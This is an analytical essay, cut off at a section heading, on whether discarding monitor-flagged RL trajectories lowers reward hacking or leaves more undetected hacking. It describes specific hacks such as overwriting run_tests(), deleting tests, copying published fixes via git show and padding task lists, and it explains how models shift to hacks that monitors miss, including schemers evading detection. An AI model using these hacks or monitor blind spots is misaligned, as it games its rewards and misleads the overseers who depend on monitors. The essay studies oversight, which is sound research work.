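# Whether discarding flagged AI trajectories leaves more undetected misbehaviour behind

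## What happens to a trajectory that a monitor flags

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it for coding and other work that takes many steps and needs tools. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and any visible reasoning. In some trajectories the model misbehaves, for example by tampering with the tests or copying an answer instead of working it out. Training on such a trajectory can make the misbehaviour more frequent, so developers use monitors to flag it. They can then simply leave the flagged trajectory out of training. Researchers disagree about whether this lowers misbehaviour in the trained model or mostly leaves behind the misbehaviour that the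 monitor misses.

### A coding task and its flaw

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, producing 256 trajectories. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3.0 more if it passed the unit tests, which run the code and check its results against the correct ones.

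The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. The optimiser then makes trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For example, suppose two attempts pass and get a reward of 3.5 each, while two fail and get 0.5 each. The mean is 2.0, so both passing attempts get an advantage of +1.5, however they passed, and both failing attempts get −1.5.

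The environment (the task together with its scoring code) had a flaw. It checked answers by calling a function named run_tests(), which a model could replace by defining a function of the same name in its answer. In *Steering RL Training*, an account of experiments with the same loophole, trained models replaced it with a bare "return", checks on a few hard-coded cases, or print statements instead of assertions. Under the scoring above, such an answer gets the full 3.5 points even if it solves nothing. Getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. If one of the two 3.5s in the group of four came from an overwritten run_tests(), the optimiser would promote it as strongly as the genuine solution. Before training, the model in *Steering RL Training* hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps with the loophole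 open and no monitor, it hacked in about 79%.

Bigger coding tasks have the same weakness, but it is less obvious. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model works on an old snapshot of a software project and hidden tests then check the final code. Known hacks include deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. In one case from *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on Django, a web framework, used "git show" to copy the published fix from the project's history. Code copied this way may be correct, and only the trajectory shows that the model copied it, so a developer who cares about copying has to inspect trajectories as well as test results.

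### From a score to a flag

A monitor is a classifier that scores trajectories for misbehaviour. Wong and colleagues used two types, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that took the model's internal activations as input and returned a number between 0 and 1. The judge was a larger language model, prompted with a generic description of reward hacking, that rated each answer from 0 to 10. They flagged trajectories that scored above a threshold, which they set on validation data so that the monitor would flag 5% of the harmless examples. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work.

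The counts below are an illustration, for 1,000 trajectories and a monitor with a threshold of that kind.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of all trajectories that contain misbehaviour before the developer removes any: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of misbehaving trajectories that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
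- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless trajectories that the monitor flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The **flag rate** is the share of all trajectories that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly: 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%.
- The **kept set** is what remains after the developer discards the flagged trajectories, here 875.

A developer who doesn't check trajectories some other way sees only the bottom row, which could result from very different situations. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 trajectories contained misbehaviour and the monitor had a recall of only 30%. It would flag 90 of those and 35 of the 700 harmless ones, for the same total of 125, but it would miss 210 trajectories containing misbehaviour instead of 20.

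When misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false. With 10 misbehaving trajectories in 1,000, the monitor in the table would produce 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Some pipelines therefore add a further check. In *FrogNano* (2026), rules that take little compute pick out candidates from an evaluation run, and a judge then reviews them after being told that most are false positives.

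Recall also depends on which trajectories the monitor checks. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies, a task it could hack by inventing facts. Their probe had 68% recall on the probe's own training dataset but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged as the model learned.

Recall also varies across kinds of misbehaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect with a toy task in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1.0 for the right answer. The reward is deliberately flawed, so the model also earns 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags the last three words but never "indeed". For this monitor, using "actually" is a catchable form of the misbehaviour (high recall) and using "indeed" is an evadable form (low recall).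 "Catchable" and "evadable" describe the monitor's performance and don't imply that the model intends to hide anything.

### What a developer can do with a flag

Penalising means keeping the flagged trajectory in training but giving it a lower reward. Two developers describe doing this. Xiaomi's team (2026), in *MiMo-V2.6*, used a grading model that examined all attempts at a coding task together. When the evidence confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the system reset its reward to zero before computing the advantages. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, matched each trajectory against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix or querying commit hashes, and lowered the reward of the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent sampled new trajectories and added recurring tricks to the list.

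Both teams report low rates of hacking afterwards. Averaged over three benchmarks, the Qwen monitor flagged 37.76% of trajectories from the model trained without it and 1.31% from the model trained with it. Xiaomi's confirmed hacking rate stayed below 2% throughout training. But these figures cover only what the developers' own detectors found, so they don't give an upper limit on what the detectors missed.

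A flag can also point to a fault in the environment, which the developer then repairs. This is the best documented use of flags. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month from April 2026, flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once fixed. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and some flawed environments escaped detection. A later assessment by Anthropic describes renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. *Maco-RL* deleted the project history that exposed fixes, along with leftover build files and duplicate copies of the code, and protected the test files. Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to search its environments for exploits, patching them and rerunning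 the agent until it found none.

Repairing the environment does not always remove the shortcut, though. After the Qwen Team cleaned project histories and cut network access where tasks did not need it, 4.32% of trajectories still retrieved solution artefacts. The shortcut still helped, since those trajectories passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all trajectories.

Discarding a flagged trajectory means leaving it out of training, without rewarding or punishing it. Some papers call this screening or filtering. The clearest account of discarding in a commercial product is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users, and at first it dropped every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely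 to fail, because a dropped example never brought a negative reward. Cursor then put these examples back as negative ones. This case is only an analogue, because the filter removed examples with invalid tool calls, not misbehaviour that a monitor had flagged.

The evidence on discarding flagged misbehaviour comes from research experiments. *Steering RL Training* tested it against reward hacking and reports no known earlier use for that purpose. Wong and colleagues recommend it over penalties when the monitor is a probe. None of the developers named above reports it as routine practice. Anthropic comes closest, running a classifier inside its higher-risk training environments with modifications to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but the company does not specify whether training then drops, penalises or keeps a flagged trajectory. In February 2026, after seeing signs of reward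 hacking in a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic discarded three days of training, rather than individual trajectories, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Discarding shrinks the batch, so a developer may sample replacements from the same model. Developers commonly use similar kinds of selection to improve quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists methods that discard incorrect trajectories before fine-tuning, and others that generate more attempts than they need and keep a subset. The Qwen Team generated four attempts at each web-design task, had a judge choose the best, and fine-tuned an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen attempts. Replacing trajectories flagged for misbehaviour in the same way would require little technical change, but neither work reports doing so.

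Another option is to distil, that is, to train another model only on the unflagged trajectories. So far this is a research proposal. Ward and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-32B on a dataset of coding trajectories from frontier models, some containing hacks, and used a model trained on a perfectly filtered version of the dataset as their baseline. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a similar method, which stops reinforcement learning before hacking dominates, samples answers from that checkpoint, removes the suspected hacks and continues with ordinary fine-tuning on the rest.

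Ward and colleagues propose keeping flagged trajectories but using them to update only a set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

### The question and its comparisons

Suppose a developer trains the same model twice on the same tasks, and in one run discards the trajectories the monitor flags. Does discarding them make the model misbehave less often in total? Does it lead to more or less of the misbehaviour that the monitor would miss?

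All misbehaviour in the kept set is undetected by definition, because the developer has removed the rest, but this settles neither question. In the table above, the monitor missed all 20 misbehaving trajectories in the kept set, and those 20 were in the data before filtering too. The dispute is about how training on them affects the model.

The argument for discarding flagged trajectories is that a model learns from the examples it trains on. The filter in the table removes 80 of the 100 bad examples and adds none, so the model has less misbehaviour to learn from. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports this argument for a filter that misses nothing. After researchers removed all hacking trajectories from the data for an initial round of fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. The disagreement, however, is about monitors that do miss some misbehaviour.

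Ward and colleagues object that monitors make systematic errors. If "indeed" earns the bonus and never triggers a flag, each round of training rewards it again, until the model uses it routinely and the monitor flags nothing. They hold that filtering and penalties both fail in such a setting. In their detailed results, which concern penalties, a model abandoned the hack its monitor could detect and used a different one on about 26% of trajectories. A developer relying on that monitor could have concluded that the model did not hack at all.

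Whether discarding helps also depends on what the developer would have done instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model misbehaves on 60% of tasks if the developer trains on everything, 20% after discarding, 10% after penalising and 1% after repairing the environment. Discarding is then much better than training on everything, but it is the worst of the three remedies. With another monitor, penalising might be worse than discarding, because a penalty discourages the flagged behaviour but also encourages the model to evade the monitor. If the developer can find the loophole, closing it removes the reward both for hacks the monitor would catch and for hacks that would evade it. Wong and colleagues favour better monitoring but still conclude that it "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

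In their experiments, they compare each intervention with the model before training, a model trained with the loophole open and no monitor, and a model trained with the loophole closed, which stands in for perfect repair. They also record how many problems the trained model can really solve, because a model that had learned nothing would hack very little but be useless. These measurements are possible because a program can check whether each answer uses the loophole. Where no such check exists, the developer needs a held-out monitor, which plays no part in training and is used only for measurement.

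## What discarding does to a single batch

Suppose a developer runs a monitor over one batch of trajectories and discards the flagged ones, but hasn't yet trained on the rest. The base rate of misbehaviour and the monitor's recall and false positive rate determine what fraction of the kept trajectories contain misbehaviour. The effect of discarding on the trained model depends on how much it changes this fraction and on how the model learns from the kept data.

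### The overall rate of misbehaviour

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up a share br of the batch and false flags a share (1 − b)f, so the flag rate is

φ = br + (1 − b)f

The kept set is the remaining 1 − φ of the batch. The misbehaving trajectories in it are the ones the monitor missed, which make up b(1 − r) of the original batch. The rate of misbehaviour in the kept set is therefore

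b(1 − r) / (1 − φ)

Statisticians call this the false omission rate. For a medical test, it is the share of people with a negative result who have the disease.

Discarding lowers the rate of misbehaviour when this fraction is less than b. Dividing both sides by b and multiplying by 1 − φ turns the condition into 1 − r < 1 − φ, or r > φ. Subtracting φ from r gives

r − φ = r − br − (1 − b)f = (1 − b)(r − f)

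and 1 − b is positive as long as the batch contains some harmless trajectories. So r exceeds φ exactly when r exceeds f. (The proof also assumes that the batch contains some misbehaviour and that the monitor doesn't flag everything.)

This requirement is easy to meet, since the monitor only has to flag a larger share of misbehaving trajectories than of harmless ones. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that fails to meet it, with 50% accuracy, by flipping the true labels at random. It flags half of the misbehaving trajectories and half of the harmless ones, so discarding the flagged trajectories would halve the batch and leave the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. Discarding would raise the rate only if the monitor flagged a larger share of harmless trajectories than of misbehaving ones.

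None of the real monitors that Wong and colleagues tested before training was that bad, but some came close. The table below uses six of the pairs of recall and false positive rate they measured, along with an illustrative base rate of 10%. The medical monitor is meant to detect sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a patient's mistaken suggestion.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate at b = 10% | Misbehaviour in the kept set |
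|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probe, high threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 8.9% |
| Coding, probe, middle threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Coding, probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 2.2% |
| Coding, judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Medical advice, probe | 18% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Biographies, judge | 29.4% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 9.5% |

Discarding the answers flagged by the biography judge would remove a quarter of the batch and lower the rate of misbehaviour by only half a percentage point, though these figures are rough because the judge's test set had just 93 answers. The coding probe does much better at a low threshold than at a high one, but the low threshold also discards about 40% of the harmless work. This loss was hard to foresee because Wong and colleagues had set the low threshold to flag 10% of the harmless examples in the probe's own validation data,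 and it flagged four times that share on coding answers.

The benefit also depends on the base rate, b. Before discarding, the odds that a trajectory misbehaves are b / (1 − b). Discarding multiplies these odds by (1 − r) / (1 − f), whatever the base rate. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the multiplier is 0.21. When misbehaviour is rare, its odds and rate are almost the same, so the rate also falls by nearly four-fifths. The rate falls by much less when misbehaviour is common. If the model hacks in 79% of its answers, as it did in the unmonitored coding runs described earlier, a monitor with these rates would leave a kept set in which 44% of the answers are hacks.

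### What "enriches" can mean

People who object to discarding often say that it removes the misbehaviour the monitor can find and leaves data enriched in the kind it can't. "Enriched" could mean a rise in any of three quantities: the overall rate of misbehaviour, the evadable rate (the share of all trajectories that contain an evadable form of misbehaviour), or the evadable share (the share of the misbehaviour that is evadable). The overall rate rises only if the monitor's recall is lower than its false positive rate. A single pass can lower the overall rate while raising the other two.

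We can sort misbehaving trajectories into two forms, catchable and evadable. Let c and e be their shares of the batch, so that b = c + e, and let r_c and r_e be the monitor's recall on each. The overall recall r is the average of r_c and r_e, weighted by c and e, and the formulas above still hold.

**The evadable rate.** Before discarding, it is e. Afterwards, it is e(1 − r_e) / (1 − φ), so discarding multiplies it by

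(1 − r_e) / (1 − φ)

This factor is greater than 1 exactly when r_e is less than φ. Discarding removes a share φ of the batch, so any form of behaviour that loses a smaller share makes up more of what is left. Recall can't be lower than zero, so the factor is at most 1 / (1 − φ), which it reaches when the monitor never flags the evadable form. At a flag rate of 5%, the evadable rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.05, and at 12.5% by at most 1.14.

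Discarding flagged trajectories raises the rate of an evadable form of misbehaviour if the monitor flags that form less often than it flags the batch as a whole. This can happen even when the form's flag rate equals the false positive rate. If the monitor flags the evadable form exactly as often as harmless work but also removes a lot of catchable misbehaviour, the evadable rate among the remaining trajectories still rises a little.

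The bound is only reassuring when the flag rate is modest. In one of the runs by Wong and colleagues, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of trajectories early on, and every flag was false because the model wasn't hacking. They penalised the flagged trajectories, but if they had discarded them instead, a form of misbehaviour that the probe never caught could have gone from 1% of the batch to 2.5% of the kept set. The number of such trajectories would have stayed the same, but the kept set would have contained far fewer harmless ones.

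**The evadable share.** In the original batch, the ratio of evadable to catchable misbehaviour is e / c. In the kept set, it is

(e / c) × (1 − r_e) / (1 − r_c)

so the evadable share rises whenever r_e is lower than r_c. The false positive rate drops out, because removing harmless trajectories doesn't alter the mix of the misbehaving ones. Since evadable forms are by definition the ones with lower recall, the evadable share goes up every time a developer discards flagged trajectories from a batch that contains both forms. This is equally true of an excellent monitor and a poor one, so a rise in the evadable share is no evidence that the filter did harm.

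Data from Ward and colleagues show how far the three measures can diverge. They trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it returns both a solution and the function that tests it. When reinforcement learning began, the model hacked on 4.7% of trajectories. On 2.0% it swapped the test for one that always passes, and their monitor flags all of these. On the other 2.7% it mostly removed a rule from the test or substituted an easier problem, and the monitor flags none of these. If a developer discarded the flagged trajectories from one batch with this mix, and the monitor raised no false alarms, the overall rate would fall from 4.7% to 2.8%. The evadable rate would rise from 2.70% to 2.76%, and the evadable share from 57% to 100%.

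### Two batches of 10,000

Each of the following illustrative batches contains 10,000 trajectories, 1,000 of which include misbehaviour. The monitor has a 5% false positive rate, so it wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless trajectories.

In the uniform batch, the monitor has 80% recall on every form of misbehaviour, so it flags 800 misbehaving trajectories and misses 200. It also flags 450 trajectories that don't misbehave. Discarding all the flagged trajectories leaves 8,750 of the original 10,000 and lowers the share that misbehave from 10% to 2.3%.

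In the mostly evadable batch, 100 of the misbehaving trajectories are catchable and 900 are evadable. The monitor flags 95% of the catchable ones (95) and 5% of the evadable ones (45), 140 in all. After the developer discards every flagged trajectory, 9,410 remain, of which 860 misbehave. That is 9.1%, only slightly below the 10% the developer started with. The table adds a third batch with the proportions of catchable and evadable trajectories reversed.

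| | Uniform | Mostly evadable | Mostly catchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchable / evadable before discarding | n/a | 100 / 900 | 900 / 100 |
| Overall recall | 80% | 14% | 86% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Kept set | 8,750 | 9,410 | 8,690 |
| Misbehaving trajectories in it | 200 | 860 | 140 |
| Overall rate | 10% → 2.3% | 10% → 9.1% | 10% → 1.6% |
| Evadable rate | n/a | 9.00% → 9.09% | 1.00% → 1.09% |
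| Evadable share | n/a | 90% → 99.4% | 10% → 68% |

The mostly catchable batch has the largest rise in the evadable share and also the largest fall in misbehaviour. The filter removed 860 of the 1,000 bad trajectories, and two-thirds of the bad ones left were evadable. Someone who looked only at those left might conclude that the filter had backfired.

In the mostly evadable batch, the filter is close to useless. It raises the evadable rate by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.941, or about 1.01, because its 5% recall on evadable trajectories is slightly below the 5.9% flag rate. Even if the monitor had missed all 900 evadable trajectories, the rate would have risen only from 9.0% to 9.5%.

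The bigger danger in this batch is that the developer might underestimate how much misbehaviour remains in the kept set. A developer who had tested the monitor only on catchable examples would believe that its recall was 95%. Even if they knew that the base rate was 10%, the formula would give 0.6% misbehaviour in the kept set, when the true figure is 9.1%. The next section covers why recall might differ so much between forms of misbehaviour.

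### Leaving the batch smaller or refilling it

So far, the discarded trajectories have not been replaced. A developer may instead generate new ones until the batch is back to its original size, which changes the number of missed cases.

Wong and colleagues did not replace the flagged answers they discarded. Those answers contribute nothing to the part of the update that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, though a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point still applies to them. The share of data lost can exceed the flag rate, because if the surviving answers to a problem all have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them either.

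A different kind of filter, which drops problems on which every attempt got the same reward, shows how quickly a batch can shrink. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) tracked this for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. An average of 692 of the 2,048 trajectories generated at each step survived. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses the same filter but keeps sampling until the batch is full. This takes extra computation because the model has already generated the attempts that the filter throws away, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. This filter doesn't look for misbehaviour, but the method for refilling a batch would be the same.

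If the developer doesn't replace the discarded trajectories, discarding can't add missed cases. The uniform batch has 200 missed trajectories whether or not the developer removes the flagged ones. Refilling the batch adds missed cases, because the replacements come from the same model and pass through the same monitor, so they misbehave at the same rate as the rest of the kept set. To get back to 10,000, the developer has to generate about 11,430 trajectories in total, and about 229 of the 10,000 kept would misbehave. In general, refilling multiplies the number of missed cases by 1 / (1 − φ).

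That is up from 200, but the unfiltered batch of the same size has 1,000 misbehaving trajectories, so the developer is still far better off. In the mostly evadable batch, discarding reduces the number of evadable trajectories from 900 to 855, but refilling raises it to about 909, slightly more than in the unfiltered batch.

Whether the count or the rate matters more depends on how the training code uses the batch. If it divides the total update by the original batch size, a smaller kept set produces a smaller update, and the count is the right measure. If it averages over the kept trajectories, each one gets more weight, and the expected update is about the same as from a refilled batch. The optimiser can have a similar effect. Ward and colleagues note that Adam, the standard choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient magnitude, which would cancel an overall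 change of scale. To keep flagged trajectories from influencing the main set of trained parameters, they had to modify Adam so that leaving those trajectories out shrank the update. With an unmodified optimiser, I expect the rate to be the better guide in many cases.

Factory inspection raises the same issue. Wortham and Mogg give formulas for average outgoing quality, a measure of how many defective items get through inspection, under nine ways of carrying out an inspection that corrects what it finds. Case, Bennett and Schmidt extend the calculation to inspectors who pass some defective items and reject some good ones, again under nine policies. The quality of the output depends on both the inspector's error rates and what the factory does after a rejection.

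The case for worrying about refilling is strongest when whole models are filtered. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the models that training might produce into aligned ones, "weak schemers" whose deception a monitor can detect, and "strong schemers" whose deception it can't. If training removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, the probability of a strong schemer rises to P(strong) / (P(aligned) + P(strong)). This again multiplies the original probability by 1 / (1 − φ), with no false positives and zero recall on the evadable form. In the post's example, 60% of models are weak schemers, 30% are aligned and at most 10% are strong schemers. Removing the weak schemers would raise a 10% chance of a strong schemer to 25%.

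One commenter observes that a developer could get this result by restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming, provided that the attempts are independent. This is equivalent to refilling a batch of one. The increase is so large because the flag rate is 60% and because the developer has to end up with a model, so they cannot leave the batch smaller. The chance of an aligned model also rises, from 30% to 75%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse an undetected schemer is than a detected one.

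### From the batch to the update

At flag rates of 5% or 10%, then, one pass of discarding can waste the developer's effort but can't make the data much worse. Discarding could make a model substantially worse only if the model learned more misbehaviour that can evade detection from the kept set than from the full batch, by more than the small change in rates would suggest.

This could happen even within one step. Suppose that in the earlier group of four attempts, two with a reward of 3.5 and two with 0.5, one high scorer used a catchable hack and the other an evadable one. With all four included, the evadable hack has an advantage of +1.5, as before. If the developer discards the flagged attempt and leaves it out of the mean, as Wong and colleagues do, the mean of the other three is 1.5 and the evadable hack's advantage rises to +2.0. The optimiser then promotes it more strongly, although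 the number of evadable hacks is the same. A genuine solution in its place would get the same boost, and the boost only occurs in groups where the monitor flagged an attempt with an above-average reward. The formulas for rates don't capture this effect because they count trajectories without the weights the optimiser gives them.

Wong and colleagues also found that a model can learn to misbehave even when the kept set contains no misbehaviour by their definition. They discarded answers using the true labels, so recall was 100%, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it passed solely because it had overwritten the tests. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and failed attempts at the hack, therefore stayed in training, which promoted some of them. Under a broader definition, these answers would count as an evadable form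 with a recall of zero, so the accuracy of the base rate and recall in the formula depends on the definition used.

Training can have a much larger effect, as the results from Ward and colleagues show. Their penalised model ended up removing a rule from the test, a hack that went undetected, on about 26% of trajectories, up from 1.6% when reinforcement learning began. That is a sixteenfold increase, whereas discarding the flagged trajectories from one batch of the starting mix would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.02. None of the sixteenfold increase came from removing data, because a penalty keeps flagged trajectories in the batch.

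## When missed misbehaviour resembles what was caught

Discarding flagged trajectories could also reduce the misbehaviour that the monitor misses, if caught and missed misbehaviour tend to occur together. Calling them "independent" could mean two things. One is that the monitor's misses are random, so it is equally likely to catch every form of misbehaviour. The other is that the rates of caught and missed misbehaviour are unrelated, so a task with many flags is no more likely than any other to involve unflagged misbehaviour. These assumptions have different consequences and usually contradict each other.

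### Random misses and unrelated rates

If misses are random, recall is the same for every form of misbehaviour, and the missed cases are a fair sample of all the misbehaviour. Discarding then multiplies the rate of every form by the same factor, (1 − r) / (1 − φ), so the mix of forms stays the same. The developer can also estimate how many cases of each form were missed from the number caught. For example, if a monitor with 80% recall has correctly flagged 40 deleted tests and 8 copied answers, it has probably missed about 10 deleted tests and 2 copied answers.

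Random misses also make the missed rate proportional to the caught rate. If a share m of the trajectories on some task misbehave, a monitor with recall r catches rm and misses (1 − r)m, so the missed rate is (1 − r) / r times the caught rate. With 80% recall, a task with 8% caught misbehaviour has 2% missed, and a task with 4% caught has 1% missed. A developer who used both tasks equally and then dropped the first would lower the missed rate from 1.5% to 1%. If misses are random, the two rates can be unrelated only if every task has the same total rate of misbehaviour.

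If the rates are unrelated, dropping the tasks with the most flags does not change the missed rate on average. The table below illustrates this and two other possibilities. A developer has two equal-sized groups of tasks, A and B, and stops training on A because it has more flags.

| | A: caught / missed | B: caught / missed | Missed before | Missed after dropping A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates rise together | 10% / 5% | 0% / 1% | 3% | 1% |
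| Rates move in opposite directions | 10% / 1% | 0% / 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Rates are unrelated | 10% / 3% | 0% / 3% | 3% | 3% |

The flags are identical in all three rows, so the developer can't use them to work out which row applies. The rise from 3% to 5% is far larger than any that discarding caused at modest flag rates in the previous section, because the developer has removed half the data, which can as much as double the rate of any misbehaviour that remains.

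Suppose the developer had kept both groups and discarded only the flagged trajectories. If the monitor raised no false alarms and no trajectory contained both kinds of misbehaviour, this would remove 5% of the data and raise the missed rate from 3% to 3.2% in every row. The relationship between the rates across tasks therefore matters mainly when the developer uses flags to choose between tasks or between checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

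Caught and missed misbehaviour can also occur in the same trajectory. A long coding session might include both a deleted test, which the monitor flags, and a copied answer, which it misses. Discarding the session removes both. If half of the missed misbehaviour in the example occurred in flagged trajectories, discarding them would lower its rate from 3% to about 1.6%.

### What makes the rates move together or apart

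Harder tasks could raise both rates together. On a hard task, honest attempts rarely earn the full reward, so an exploit earns more than most attempts whether or not the monitor can recognise it. Wong and colleagues compared a hard training set, where the untrained model solved 20% of the problems, with an easy one, where it solved 49%. Without a monitor, hacking took over in every run on the hard set but in only 60% of runs on the easy set, where it also emerged about 70 steps later. Their environment has only one loophole, so the comparison doesn't establish that difficulty affects catchable and evadable forms equally.

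The cause could also be a general tendency in the model to cut corners, in which case less of one form of misbehaviour should mean less of the others. The evidence for this comes from comparing finished models and is mixed. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models from nine providers on 37 behaviours. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in others, except that those with higher self-preservation scores tended to have lower scores overall. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker pattern among OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between alignment evaluations was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but too low for one evaluation to predict another. The first study may have found a stronger pattern because it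 covered a wider range of models. Neither study measures misbehaviour that its own tests failed to detect.

The rates of different exploits are likely to be unrelated when the exploits depend on separate faults in the environment. A model can copy a published fix only if the project history contains it, and it can edit the tests only if the test files are writable. There is no obvious reason why projects with one fault should also have the other.

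*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) provides a small example. Language models had to match orders to delivery records, and their score was the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. They could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. A simple two-rule check catches both, but it misses a third method, which is to pad the list with orders that weren't part of the task and complete those. In one set of 60 attempts, 14 used a form that the check catches and another 2 tried only padding. In a second set of 288, with a smaller model and a revised environment, 4 used a catchable form and 9 tried only padding. The catchable forms fell from 23% of attempts to 1.4%, while padding stayed at about 3%. A developer who chose the second setup for its low flag rate would still have had about the same rate of padding.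 The counts are small, though, and the model and environment changed at the same time.

The rates of caught and missed misbehaviour move in opposite directions when one form replaces the other, which is likely when a model needs only one hack to get the full reward. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, a model that replaces the test with one that always passes gains nothing by also removing a rule. Once training penalised replacing the test, the model began removing the rule instead. A developer choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags would have picked one where this missed hack was common. In their toy task about bananas, by contrast, the bonuses add up, and the model trained without a monitor often used both "actually", which a monitor could catch, and "indeed", which could evade it.

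One form of misbehaviour can also fall while another rises, without the second replacing the first. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same training methods reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. Its tentative explanation is that consistency reinforces agreeing with the user because that is one coherent strategy, while reward hacks are narrow and varied. A monitor that checked only for reward hacking would give the best rating to a checkpoint that had become more sycophantic.

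### Why misses are rarely random

Wong and colleagues had to create random misses by flipping true labels, but misses by real monitors tend to cluster. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about 1,000 items with known correct labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. The labels had nothing to do with misbehaviour, but the result suggests that some items are hard for judges in general. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), earlier studies also found that individual judges made systematic errors, which depended on things like prompt wording and answer position.

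One reason for clustering is that developers build monitors from the misbehaviour they already know about, by writing rules for it, describing it in prompts or training classifiers on examples of it. Recall is then likely to be highest on misbehaviour that resembles those cases. Kezendirane's two-rule check is an extreme example. It caught all 14 known exploits in the first set of attempts but none of 25 scripted cases of padding in a later test.

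Some misbehaviour also leaves little trace in the transcript. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4 judge three versions of each hacking trajectory: the original, one with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and one with all the model's commentary removed. The judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random hack above a random legitimate trajectory (0.5 is chance), was 0.97 for the originals. Rewriting the reasoning lowered AUC most, by 0.04, for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as oversimplifying an algorithm. With the commentary removed, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.88. These drops are modest, but they differ by exploit and model, which would not happen if misses were random.

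Earlier training can also lower recall by removing the obvious forms of misbehaviour. Suppose that 80 of every 100 hacks are easy to catch and 20 are hard to catch, and that a monitor catches 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Its overall recall is 77%. If earlier training eliminates nine-tenths of the easy hacks and none of the hard ones, the same monitor's recall on the remaining 28 is only 31%. Wong and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model with penalties from a judge. Of the features they tested, a comment admitting that the code was broken or inefficient was the most strongly associated with the judge catching a hack. Such comments appeared in 41.7% of hacks without a monitor and 5.6% with one.

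Recall can also differ between tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that monitors caught a larger share of some models' hacks than of others', mostly because the models hacked on different tasks. On the 70 tasks in one benchmark where every model hacked, the monitors caught each model's hacks about equally often. In *RH-Detect* (2026), changing the data source, how the transcript was presented or the detector's training affected measured performance as much as switching detectors. A monitor's recall on one set of trajectories is therefore a poor guide to its recall on another, even before training gives the model any incentive to evade the monitor.

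### Deciding what counts as a miss

Before anyone can measure recall or call a form evadable, someone has to decide which trajectories misbehave. Several kinds of trajectory make this difficult.

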